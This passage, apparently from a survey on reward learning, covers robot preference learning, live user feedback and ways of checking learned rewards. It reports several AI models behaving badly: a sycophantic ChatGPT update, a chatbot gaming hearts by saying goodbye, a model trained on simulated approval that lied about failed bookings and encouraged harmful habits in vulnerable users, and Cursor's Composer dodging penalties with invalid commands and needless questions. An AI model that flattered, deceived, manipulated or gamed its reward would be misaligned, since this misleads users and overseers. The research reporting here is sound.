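Imagined clips can also mislead the people who judge them. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) studies a model for a real robot arm that generates both a video of the finished task and the actions to achieve it. During training, the share of videos that ended in success rose from 18% to 50%, but when a world model predicted the results of the accompanying actions, success stayed between 6% and 13%. A person who approved a video would often be approving an outcome that the actions were unlikely to produce. ReQueST is less prone to this problem when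 it computes its clips from the actions themselves, as Rahtz and colleagues did.

But a world model can also be wrong about what actions will do. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), errors in the world model of a simulated robot arm put the boundary between safe and unsafe situations in the wrong place. Correcting the boundary during use, based on the size of recent prediction errors, led to the fewest failures. That world model had trained on 3,000 recordings, including 1,286 failures. Few projects could let a physical arm fail that many times.

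*SafeDojo* (2026) learns signals of progress and safety from imagined robot movements, without risky practice in the real world, and then runs the policy on a physical robot. It had the best average results among the methods tested on that robot. This supports learning about danger from imagined movements, but it doesn't show whether a few hours of human scoring would be enough for a real robot.

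### Comparing attempts by a real robot

Torne and colleagues asked people to compare attempts made by a real robot arm. In their method, Freeform Preference Learning, people judge the attempts on several separate qualities rather than overall. For the toast task, annotators named the qualities themselves, such as speed, hygiene or damage to the toast, and chose the better attempt on each. This helps because overall comparisons can be confusing, for example when one attempt moves the toast with the gripper instead of the spatula and another uses the spatula but drops the toast.

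A single reward model takes the name of a quality and scores each attempt on that quality. The policy learns to copy recorded attempts, each tagged with its scores, and when the robot is in use, the operator asks for high scores. This avoids the long trial and error of ordinary reinforcement learning, although the robot still makes new attempts between rounds of labelling.

The table compares this method with two others. One used a single overall preference for each pair, with more comparisons to compensate. The other imitated demonstrations and successful attempts.

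| Task | Named qualities | Overall preference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Move toast to a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The cube task favours the new method, because the other two could not be told which of the three bowls to use. Without that task, the new method averages 73% and the others 39% and 40%, which is still a large difference. With 20 attempts per method, the result for toast is fairly convincing, but the gap for shorts could partly be luck.

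Annotators gave 1,477 labels to 295 pairs of toast attempts, using 41 different descriptions. Each label took a little over half as long as an overall preference, since annotators could answer several questions after watching the same two videos. Giving a pair five labels would still take about 2.7 times as long as giving it one overall preference.

The annotators' criteria changed as the robot improved. For the shorts, they first checked whether the robot had made each fold, and later focused more on wrinkles and alignment. This drift does less harm when annotators specify which quality each label is about, because an early answer about the first fold remains valid after they start to care about wrinkles.

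People can label damage only after a robot has caused it. Policies trained only on success or failure often dropped plates. Dropping plates is acceptable in a laboratory, but the same approach can't teach a robot which movements would injure a person.

### Questions in a simulator, flight in the real world

Merk and colleagues avoided this problem by asking all the questions in a simulator. One person compared 1,064 pairs of simulated flights, each 1.25 seconds long, and answered "can't tell" for 64 of them. The researchers used the remaining 1,000 labels to train a policy to fly repeated vertical loops, which it then flew on a real 220-gram drone without further training.

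Their method uses five reward models and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. If the average predicted totals for two clips are $m_A$ and $m_B$, with standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. Suppose clip $A$ leads by 2 points. If both standard deviations are 1, the prediction is 92%. If both are 3, it falls to 68%, although the lead is the same.

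The policy also receives a bonus for trying behaviour that the reward models score differently. This is useful in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. On a real drone, the same bonus would encourage the manoeuvres whose quality is least certain.

With a simulated teacher, the method reached 88% of the score of a policy trained directly on a hand-written reward, compared with 55% for a standard preference method. These are averages of three runs that varied widely. The person who provided the human labels had also written the reward, yet agreed with it on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties.

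Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward failed to capture qualities such as smoothness and timing. This is plausible, since people see a loop as a whole while the reward adds up points for each instant. But the person never saw the same pair twice, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent answers.

The real flights confirm that the behaviour transfers, but don't show that human preferences improved it. All four policies the team tried on the drone could fly the loops, including the one trained on the hand-written reward. A vertical figure of eight is stronger evidence that preferences are useful, because the team taught it from human answers without writing a reward.

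### Taking over before something breaks

When a robot has to learn on real hardware, a person can take over before a mistake does damage, but Zhu and colleagues found that the policy learns less from late takeovers. On a simulated highway with human experts, the standard way of learning from takeovers produced a policy that crashed or left the road in 85% of attempts. Adding about as many human comparisons as there had been takeovers lowered this only to 83%.

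The researchers' own method asks experts to rate how late they intervened on a four-point scale, from responding to a minor mistake to responding too late to prevent a crash. The failure rate fell to 34% with these ratings, compared with 58% with rougher guesses about the delay. The method had a lot of data to learn from, with more than 2,200 expert interventions.

To isolate the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid robot on datasets of equal size, using a program as the expert. The robot earned an average reward of 4,165 when the program took over promptly and 3,343 when it took over late. None of these tests used a physical robot, with which a takeover that comes too late means a real accident. Delays may also grow as the policy improves, because people begin to trust it to recover by itself.

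When a person takes over in time, the reward model can learn that a movement is bad without the robot having to make it. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections from 120 people. They treated the corrected movement as better than the one the robot was about to make. They also drew comparisons from the moments before the takeover, assuming that the robot's behaviour was getting worse. The first kind of comparison was particularly useful for inferring what the person wanted the robot to achieve, and the second for predicting when people would step in. But if the person reacts late, the moments just before the takeover may show the consequences of the mistake rather than the mistake itself.

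### When the robot is attached to the person

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that moves the wearer's legs. Wearers can feel how comfortable a gait is, which no camera can record, but they have to walk in each gait before they can compare it with another. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) asked wearers to choose between gaits and suggest improvements. The researchers favored comparisons over ratings because walking in an exoskeleton is unfamiliar. Their method consistently found gait settings that the wearers preferred.

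The number of possible exoskeleton gaits grows quickly with the number of settings. Six settings with five levels each give 15,625 gaits, and trying each for one minute would take about 260 hours. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) search along one line through the space of settings at a time, so each round covers only a small part of it. They tested the method in simulation and with people. Preferences were related to objective measures of how dynamic the walking was, but wearers differed in what they valued, so one person's best gait may not suit another.

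*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) applies preference learning to hip devices, and *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies it to leg assistance more broadly. Bayesian optimisation chooses each setting to try based on both how good it is likely to be and how uncertain that estimate is.

Tuning a few settings is a much smaller problem than learning every movement from scratch. If engineers have already checked the whole range of settings, the wearer never has to take an unsafe step to answer a question. A separate learned policy for each wearer would be harder to approve. Kim and colleagues note that in the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use are regulated devices that require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. This is one reason they plan to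 serve many users with a few policies.

### Simulator or real machine?

None of these studies asked the same questions both in a simulator and on the real machine, so the choice depends mostly on the task. Asking in a simulator is better when its physics is accurate and failures are expensive, as with the drone. People can then judge simulated crashes, and engineers can test the finished policy before the drone flies. Asking on the real machine is better when the important details are hard to simulate, such as wrinkles in cloth or the comfort of a gait, and early failures do little harm.

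A learned world model is an option when no simulator exists, but its mistakes are hardest to notice in situations with few recordings, including most accidents. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors could recognise the edge of the arena in a clip generated by the world model because the model was trained on many recordings of it.

The two approaches can also be combined. A robot could first use imagined or simulated clips to learn which movements to avoid, and people could then compare real attempts that stay within those limits. For the table-setting robot, the simulator would cover questions about knives near people, leaving questions about cutlery layout for the real table.

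## What happens when the people answering are users of a working product?

A company whose product already has users can learn from them instead of paying labellers to judge invented requests. Users answer for free and judge their own real tasks. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that language models must learn from users to keep improving, because annotators judge isolated requests and collecting more of their labels takes more money.

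Users are trying to get something done, such as buying a bicycle lock or fixing a program. Unlike labellers, who have instructions and answer every query, users answer only if they feel like it, and their answers reflect what pleases them at the time.

### Who answers

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 90% of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the company gets 90 positive ratings and 50 negative ones, so only 64% of the ratings are positive. In general,

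$$\text{positive share} = \frac{s\,r_+}{s\,r_+ + (1-s)\,r_-}$$

where $s$ is the share of users who are satisfied, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who leave a rating. The company wants to know $s$, but the ratings alone don't reveal the two response rates. Collecting more ratings doesn't help either, because ten million users would produce the same 64%.

The company could still tell which of two versions was better if response rates stayed the same, but a new version can change who responds. Suppose the new version satisfies only 85% of users but has a warmer tone, so 2% of the satisfied users now leave a rating. The company gets 170 positive ratings and 75 negative ones. The share of positive ratings rises to 69%, although more users are dissatisfied.

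In conversations, satisfied users mostly move on without saying so, as Cobot's apparently did. Jin and colleagues used a language model to classify the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of users' messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% repeated a request with a correction or clarification. After the fifth message in a conversation, the share repeating a request in this way was 83%.

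Users may praise a model for the wrong things. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests, so a policy trained to earn praise would learn to do the same. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users were trying to get the model to break its rules and used praise as encouragement.

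### What a click can mean

Explicit signals, such as stars and thumbs, are ratings that users give on purpose. Implicit signals are things they do anyway, such as editing an answer or coming back the next day. Implicit signals are far more plentiful, but both kinds have more than one explanation:

| Signal | Usual interpretation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or stars | The answer was good or bad | The user liked the product, the tone or being agreed with |
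| Heart reaction | The user was delighted | The user was saying goodbye |
| Accepting suggested code | The code was right | It was short, or easy to fix afterwards |
| Ignoring suggested code | The code was wrong | The user was still reading, or the phone rang |
| Leaving code unedited | The code works | Nobody has tested it yet |
| Asking again | The answer was bad | The first request was vague, or the user changed their mind |
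| Returning the next day | The product is useful | Habit or dependence |

Software has to turn users' behaviour into labels by a fixed rule. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes one such rule for a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Pressing the Tab key counts as acceptance. Doing anything else, or nothing for ten seconds, counts as rejection, so a programmer who studies a long suggestion for eleven seconds is recorded as having rejected it.

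The choice of signal also affects what the policy learns to produce. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the program.

### Star ratings on eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tested ways of improving translation software with real user ratings. Researchers had previously tested these methods only in simulation. Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site could rate the machine translation of an English product title from one to five stars. The researchers had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles.

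They also ran a simulation, in which a program scored each translation by its similarity to a correct one. The table shows the quality of the resulting systems on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to a correct translation that runs from 0 to 100:

| Training | Simulated ratings | Shoppers' stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| On the ratings directly | 30.2 | 28.2 |
| On the same ratings, randomly shuffled | 28.2 | 28.2 |
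| With the help of a learned reward model | 31.1 | 28.4 |

Both methods worked in simulation, but neither worked with the shoppers' star ratings, which were no more useful than random numbers. The reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the simulated ratings but only 0.12 with the real ones. The translations also differed between the two tests, since the shoppers rated those from eBay's own system while the program scored those from the researchers' untrained system.

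Half of the titles averaged five stars from shoppers, which left little variation to learn from. The stars also did not correlate with the ratings that three bilingual annotators gave to 1,000 of the titles (−0.05). For example, shoppers gave one star to a translated title for bean seeds that the annotators rated 4.7 on average. The shoppers had no instructions about what the stars meant, and may have been rating the photo, the product or their last purchase. The annotators hardly agreed with one another either (kappa 0.12), so part of the problem is that product titles, which are often just strings of keywords, are hard to rate.

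Kreutzer and colleagues then stopped using the star ratings as rewards and trained the system to imitate translations from eBay's logs. BLEU rose to 34.4 with only the five-star translations, 34.2 with a random selection of the same size, and 34.5 with all the logged translations. The system was learning how product titles look in Spanish, and the ratings did not help.

An implicit signal worked better. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a product, the researchers rewarded the system for using words from the search in its translation of the product's title. A shopper looking for a "candado" (a padlock) should see that word and not "cerradura", another word for a lock. On a test of how well titles matched the searches, the system scored 68%, compared with 63% for the best system without this reward and 46% before any training. Some improvement was to be expected, because the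 reward and the test measured nearly the same thing. The system's BLEU score was 34.5, hardly better than imitation alone. The improvement was therefore mostly limited to this test, and it depended more on the shoppers' own words than on their judgement of the translations.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI restored the previous version within days.

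According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI hasn't published a test that removes only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

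Before its release, the update generally did well on offline tests, which score a model on prepared requests, but none of the offline tests required for a release measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because users had responded well.

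The A/B test couldn't have provided an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that the model had trained on. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process and says it will block a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to have volunteers try models and comment on them before release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback. A copy of the statement on the Longterm Wiki includes a promise to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

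### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured what happens as user approval gets more weight. They used the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, so they labeled even a perfectly good answer as negative if it didn't get one.

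They chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with long-term use. If a new user gave hearts to a share of the chatbot's answers that was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This correlation may arise because people who already like a chatbot are more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

The reward model was good at predicting which chatbots people would react to. Across ten earlier versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues then trained three new versions that differed only in the weight of this reward, alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million requests from real users:

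| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The policy therefore learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes did so repeatedly while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is over-optimisation in a live product, and anyone counting only hearts would have judged it a success.

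The 28% increase was from 1,000 hearts per million answers to 1,280. About 99.9% of answers from either version got no heart, so the test is weak evidence of what most users thought of the change. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

### Learning to influence the people who score

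A policy can raise its ratings by giving better answers or by changing what users believe. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on the approval of simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip.

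In another task, the model played a therapist. Most simulated users approved of sound advice, but a few approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while behaving well with everyone else.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why training finds such a small group. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time, while the other 2% approve of honest advice 20% of the time and encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone honest advice produces an average approval of 78.8%. Giving the 2% encouragement instead raises the average to 80.2%. Training favours the second policy, and an A/B test would record a small improvement.

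Two safeguards helped only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These users were programs, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones included hints that they were gullible or overdependent. Vulnerable people may be harder to identify among real users. There is some evidence from real ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Users rated all three kinds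 more positively than the average conversation.

Ratings were also above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. They were far below average when users had followed Claude's advice or moral judgements against their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. Thumbs ratings can therefore reveal harms that users notice, but may also reward harmful responses when users don't realise they have been harmed.

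This is only a correlation. People who rate conversations differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The correlation also doesn't show that a finished reward model has the same bias. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to requests designed to bring out the problem. Picking from more answers had little effect on how common harmful answers were. Other training data may cancel out the bias in users' ratings, but it didn't reverse the bias in this test.

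### Code that has to work

Programmers find out fairly soon whether a suggestion was any good, which makes their behaviour a better signal than a thumb on a piece of personal advice. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its models on this behaviour. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

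$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to stay silent unless the chance is above 25%. This removes the incentive to flood the screen with suggestions.

The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$), so the benefit was fewer interruptions rather than more useful code. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79.

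Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, so the labels are nearly always about the current policy. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%. Both gains are small and were published without margins of error.

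Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. The training software originally threw out any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one whenever it was likely to fail at a task. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers fixed both problems by changing how they calculated the reward.

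Jackson and colleagues accept these risks because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. A paid labeller can check whether a change to a program looks correct, but only the person who asked for it knows whether it was what they needed. Jackson and colleagues also argue that live use exposes cheating, since people with work to do won't put up with it. This is plausible for broken code but less so for flattery, which users may enjoy. The company's monitoring, rather than its users, caught the excess of questions.

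### Learning from what users write next

A user's next message can explain what was wrong, which a thumb can't. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on such messages without a reward model. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains: "I said YES or NO only." The software then shows the model the complaint along with the original question and calculates how likely each word of the old answer has become. Each word $y_i$ gets the score

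$$A_i = \ln \frac{P(y_i \text{ given the request and the complaint})}{P(y_i \text{ given the request alone})}$$

with the earlier words of the answer included in both cases. If the complaint lowers the probability of a word from 60% to 15%, the score is $\ln 0.25 = -1.39$, and training makes the word less likely next time.

Researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. On a benchmark of general requests, one model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 and a smaller one's from 37.9 to 46.1, but the smaller model's score on hard mathematics and coding tasks fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The answers in the conversations came from older OpenAI models, so users were never responding to the models being trained.

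Researchers disagree about whether such messages help. Liu and colleagues had a strong language model rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint. Training on the rewrites that used the complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the usual tests miss the benefit. In real conversations, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the user's complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. But in cases where the large model fixed the problem only when it saw the complaint, another language model acting as judge preferred the fixed answer just 34% of the time.

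Part of this result follows from the setup, because a problem counted as fixed if the answer did what the user had asked for, and only one version had seen the request. The software that checked whether problems were fixed also agreed poorly with a human check on real conversations (kappa 0.24). It agreed well (0.81) in a second experiment, where the researchers had planted errors in good answers. The feedback in that experiment was artificial, but it raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%. Even so, the judge missed the better version in 45% of the cases where only that version was right.

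Even a clear complaint may apply to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that feedback is useful, but a model trained directly on it might start giving everyone vegan recipes. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort real complaints, it classified only 48% as ones that should change the answer for all users. Jin and colleagues try to use the rest by summarising each user's past conversations and training the model to answer with that summary as context. This makes the feedback usable without applying it to everyone, but it also gives the model the kind of information about individual users that Williams and colleagues' model used to identify vulnerable users.

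## How can anyone check a learned reward when there is no true reward?

Users' ratings are a poor check on a reward model trained on the same kind of ratings, as OpenAI found with the update that made its model flatter users. Benchmark researchers have a better check, the true reward, which they use to answer the queries, choose the training settings, and score the finished policy. When people answer the queries instead, as in Metcalf and colleagues' study of a two-legged robot, researchers can still score the result with the benchmark's reward. A real task has no true reward for any of these purposes.

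### Choosing settings without a score

Every training run depends on settings such as the size of the reward model, the number of queries per round, how far each update changes the policy, and when to stop. On a benchmark, researchers can try several combinations and keep the one whose policy earns the most true reward. Without a true reward, they have to guess, watch videos or pay people to compare the policies. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that teams in a contest with no reward function found it hard to judge whether a change had helped. One team, obsidian, chose how long to train on each task by how difficult the task seemed.

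Tuning can change which method looks best. Suppose that, across reasonable settings, method A's policies average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and method B's average 66 with a standard deviation of 3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten random settings is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the average. A researcher who can measure the true reward could try ten settings for each method and report the best scores, about 75 for A and 71 for B. Someone who has to guess the settings should expect 60 from A and 66 from B, so B is the better choice for a real task.

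*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models for language models, shows how scores can enter a result in this way. It also reports results for policies trained with each reward model, using the best-scoring checkpoint across a range of settings. This is a fair measure of how good a policy each reward model can produce, but a team that couldn't score every checkpoint would probably end up with a worse policy.

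Researchers can partly make up for the missing reward by tuning on a similar task that has one. In their contest proposal, Shah and colleagues suggest developing methods on a Minecraft tree-chopping task, where a program can answer the comparisons. But settings that work well on one task may not work on another. Obsidian's waterfall-building agent, for example, benefited particularly from training on longer stretches of play.

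### What the usual checks miss

The easiest check is to measure accuracy on labels held out of training. This can catch a reward model that has learned nothing, but in Wu's experiments it missed much of the damage from corrupted labels, including the smaller gaps between scores. Accuracy also depends on the choice of test pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a benchmark's pairs may differ substantially from the outputs that the policy produces during training. Suppose a reward model ranks 900 of 1,000 test pairs correctly, and all 100 mistakes favour answers with invented references. Its accuracy is 90%, but if the policy invents references even occasionally at first, training will reward it for inventing more.

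High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a reward model is useful for training, as the team NotYourRL found in the 2021 contest. The team had no time to collect human comparisons, so it used a program to label the clips by three rules: human play ranks above the agent's play, the agent's play ranks above random play, and later clips rank above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent. The team dropped the reward model and submitted an agent trained only by imitation. The reward model may have learned to recognise human play without learning what the task required.

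Another check, which Wu used on the corrupted models, is to treat a larger or better-trained reward model as the standard. This is fast and can reveal over-optimisation, but it will miss a bias toward long answers if both reward models learned from people who favour them.

It is also possible to measure the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so a useful measure has to ignore such differences. EPIC, a measure from 2020, removes them and then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the rewards that the two functions give to the same steps:

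$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. On a benchmark, an engineer can compare a learned reward with the true one. In a real task, the engineer can only compare learned rewards with each other, for example two trained on different halves of the labels. A large distance between them suggests that the labels are too few or too noisy. A small distance shows that the result is stable, but both rewards could still be wrong.

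People can also inspect the reward model directly, for example by looking at the behaviour it scores highest, as Reddy and colleagues did with imagined clips. Some newer reward models for language models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, which gives people more to inspect. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone says a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but its stated reason is that the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on this reward model might learn to add bullet points rather than be kind. The stated reasons are imperfect evidence too, since they may not be what determined the choice.

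### Do test scores predict the quality of the policy?

Researchers can test these checks on language models, because automatic tests provide at least a rough score for the trained policy. How well the checks predict the quality of a model's answers depends on how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* found a correlation of 0.87 between the test scores of 113 reward models and the quality of the answers they picked when each model only had to choose the best of 16 finished answers.

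The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning, which the researchers tried with 17 reward models. The starting policy scored 54.1 on a set of nine tests. A reward model with a test score of 72.9 raised this only to 54.5, while one with a test score of 49.8 raised it to 60.2. The high-scoring reward model was built from a different language model than the policy, and this kind of mismatch did the most harm. When both were built from the same language model, reward models with test scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, so tuning those reward models for accuracy would have gained almost nothing.

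The correlation also depends on which reward models a study includes. Calculated from the published scores, it is about 0.7 across all 17 models. The researchers deliberately made three of these bad by training them on reversed preferences, and without those three the correlation is about −0.7. The test can therefore identify a terrible reward model, but it was misleading about which of the decent ones to use.

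Lai and colleagues compared two reward models with almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (for example, 74.7% and 74.1% on one of them) and used each to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. The reward model used in the run that collapsed had more often given a bad reason for a correct choice, in 59% of cases on the benchmark above compared with 40% for the other model. A stricter measure, which counted a choice as correct only if the reason was also sound, predicted the quality of the policies far better than accuracy did.

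*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also compared the benchmark scores of 17 reward models with the quality of the policies trained on them. Scores on the paper's own benchmark, CARE, were significantly related to policy quality, but scores on M-RewardBench, an existing multilingual benchmark, were not.

| Source | Use of the reward model | Test | Correlation with quality |
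|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Picking the best of 16 answers | Its own benchmark | 0.87 |
| *RewardBench 2* | Reinforcement learning | Its own benchmark | About 0.7, or −0.7 without the three bad models |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy on three benchmarks | 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy with sound reasons | 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96 |
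| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Reinforcement learning | M-RewardBench | Between −0.32 and 0.32 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Reinforcement learning | CARE | Above 0.77 |

The figures from Lai and colleagues seem to rest on only seven reward models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. The result also depends heavily on the one model that caused the collapse. Without it, the published scores on the first benchmark give a correlation of about 0.8 for accuracy and 0.9 for accuracy with sound reasons. So accuracy ranked the other six models fairly well but did not identify the one that caused the collapse.

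The standard for a sound reason comes from an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them. When the researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro as a reward model too, it had the lowest rate of bad reasons, as expected for a model judged against its own answers. They did compare its verdicts with those of human annotators. The strongest correlations in reinforcement learning come from papers that propose the measure in question. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its own benchmark predicts policy quality better than others do.

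### BASALT, a contest judged by people

The most direct check is to have people judge what the trained policy does. BASALT, a contest that Shah and colleagues proposed, did this in 2021 and 2022 with four Minecraft tasks: find a cave, build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the village's style. Entrants received a written description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. They could use almost any method, but the organisers retrained the top entries with at most four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback.

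To score the agents, raters watched videos of two of them attempting the same task in the same world and chose the better one or declared a draw. The organisers converted these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system also used to rank players of online games. It gives each agent an estimated skill $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. Ignoring draws, the chance that agent $A$ beats agent $B$ is

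$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is how much an agent's performance varies between attempts (4.17 by default) and $\Phi$ is the area under the bell curve, as before. A win raises an agent's rating, and a surprising win raises it more.

For each task, the organisers then subtracted the average rating and divided by the standard deviation, or by 1 if the standard deviation was below 1. Without that minimum, tiny differences could have decided the contest. If all agents were nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a lead of 0.3 would have counted as 1.5.

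A team called KAIROS won in 2021. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's hybrid agent, which had no learned reward function. The agent learned to move around by imitating the recordings, and it learned to recognise things such as caves, animals and open ground from 81,888 images that people had labelled. The team programmed the rest by hand, including how to build pens and houses and how to decide what to do next.

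The team then asked seven people to compare this agent with three alternatives:

| Who played | Rating for best performance |
|---|---|
| An agent trained only by imitation | 20.3 |
| The winning agent with random instead of learned movement | 24.2 |
| The winning agent | 25.5 |
| People | 32.6 |

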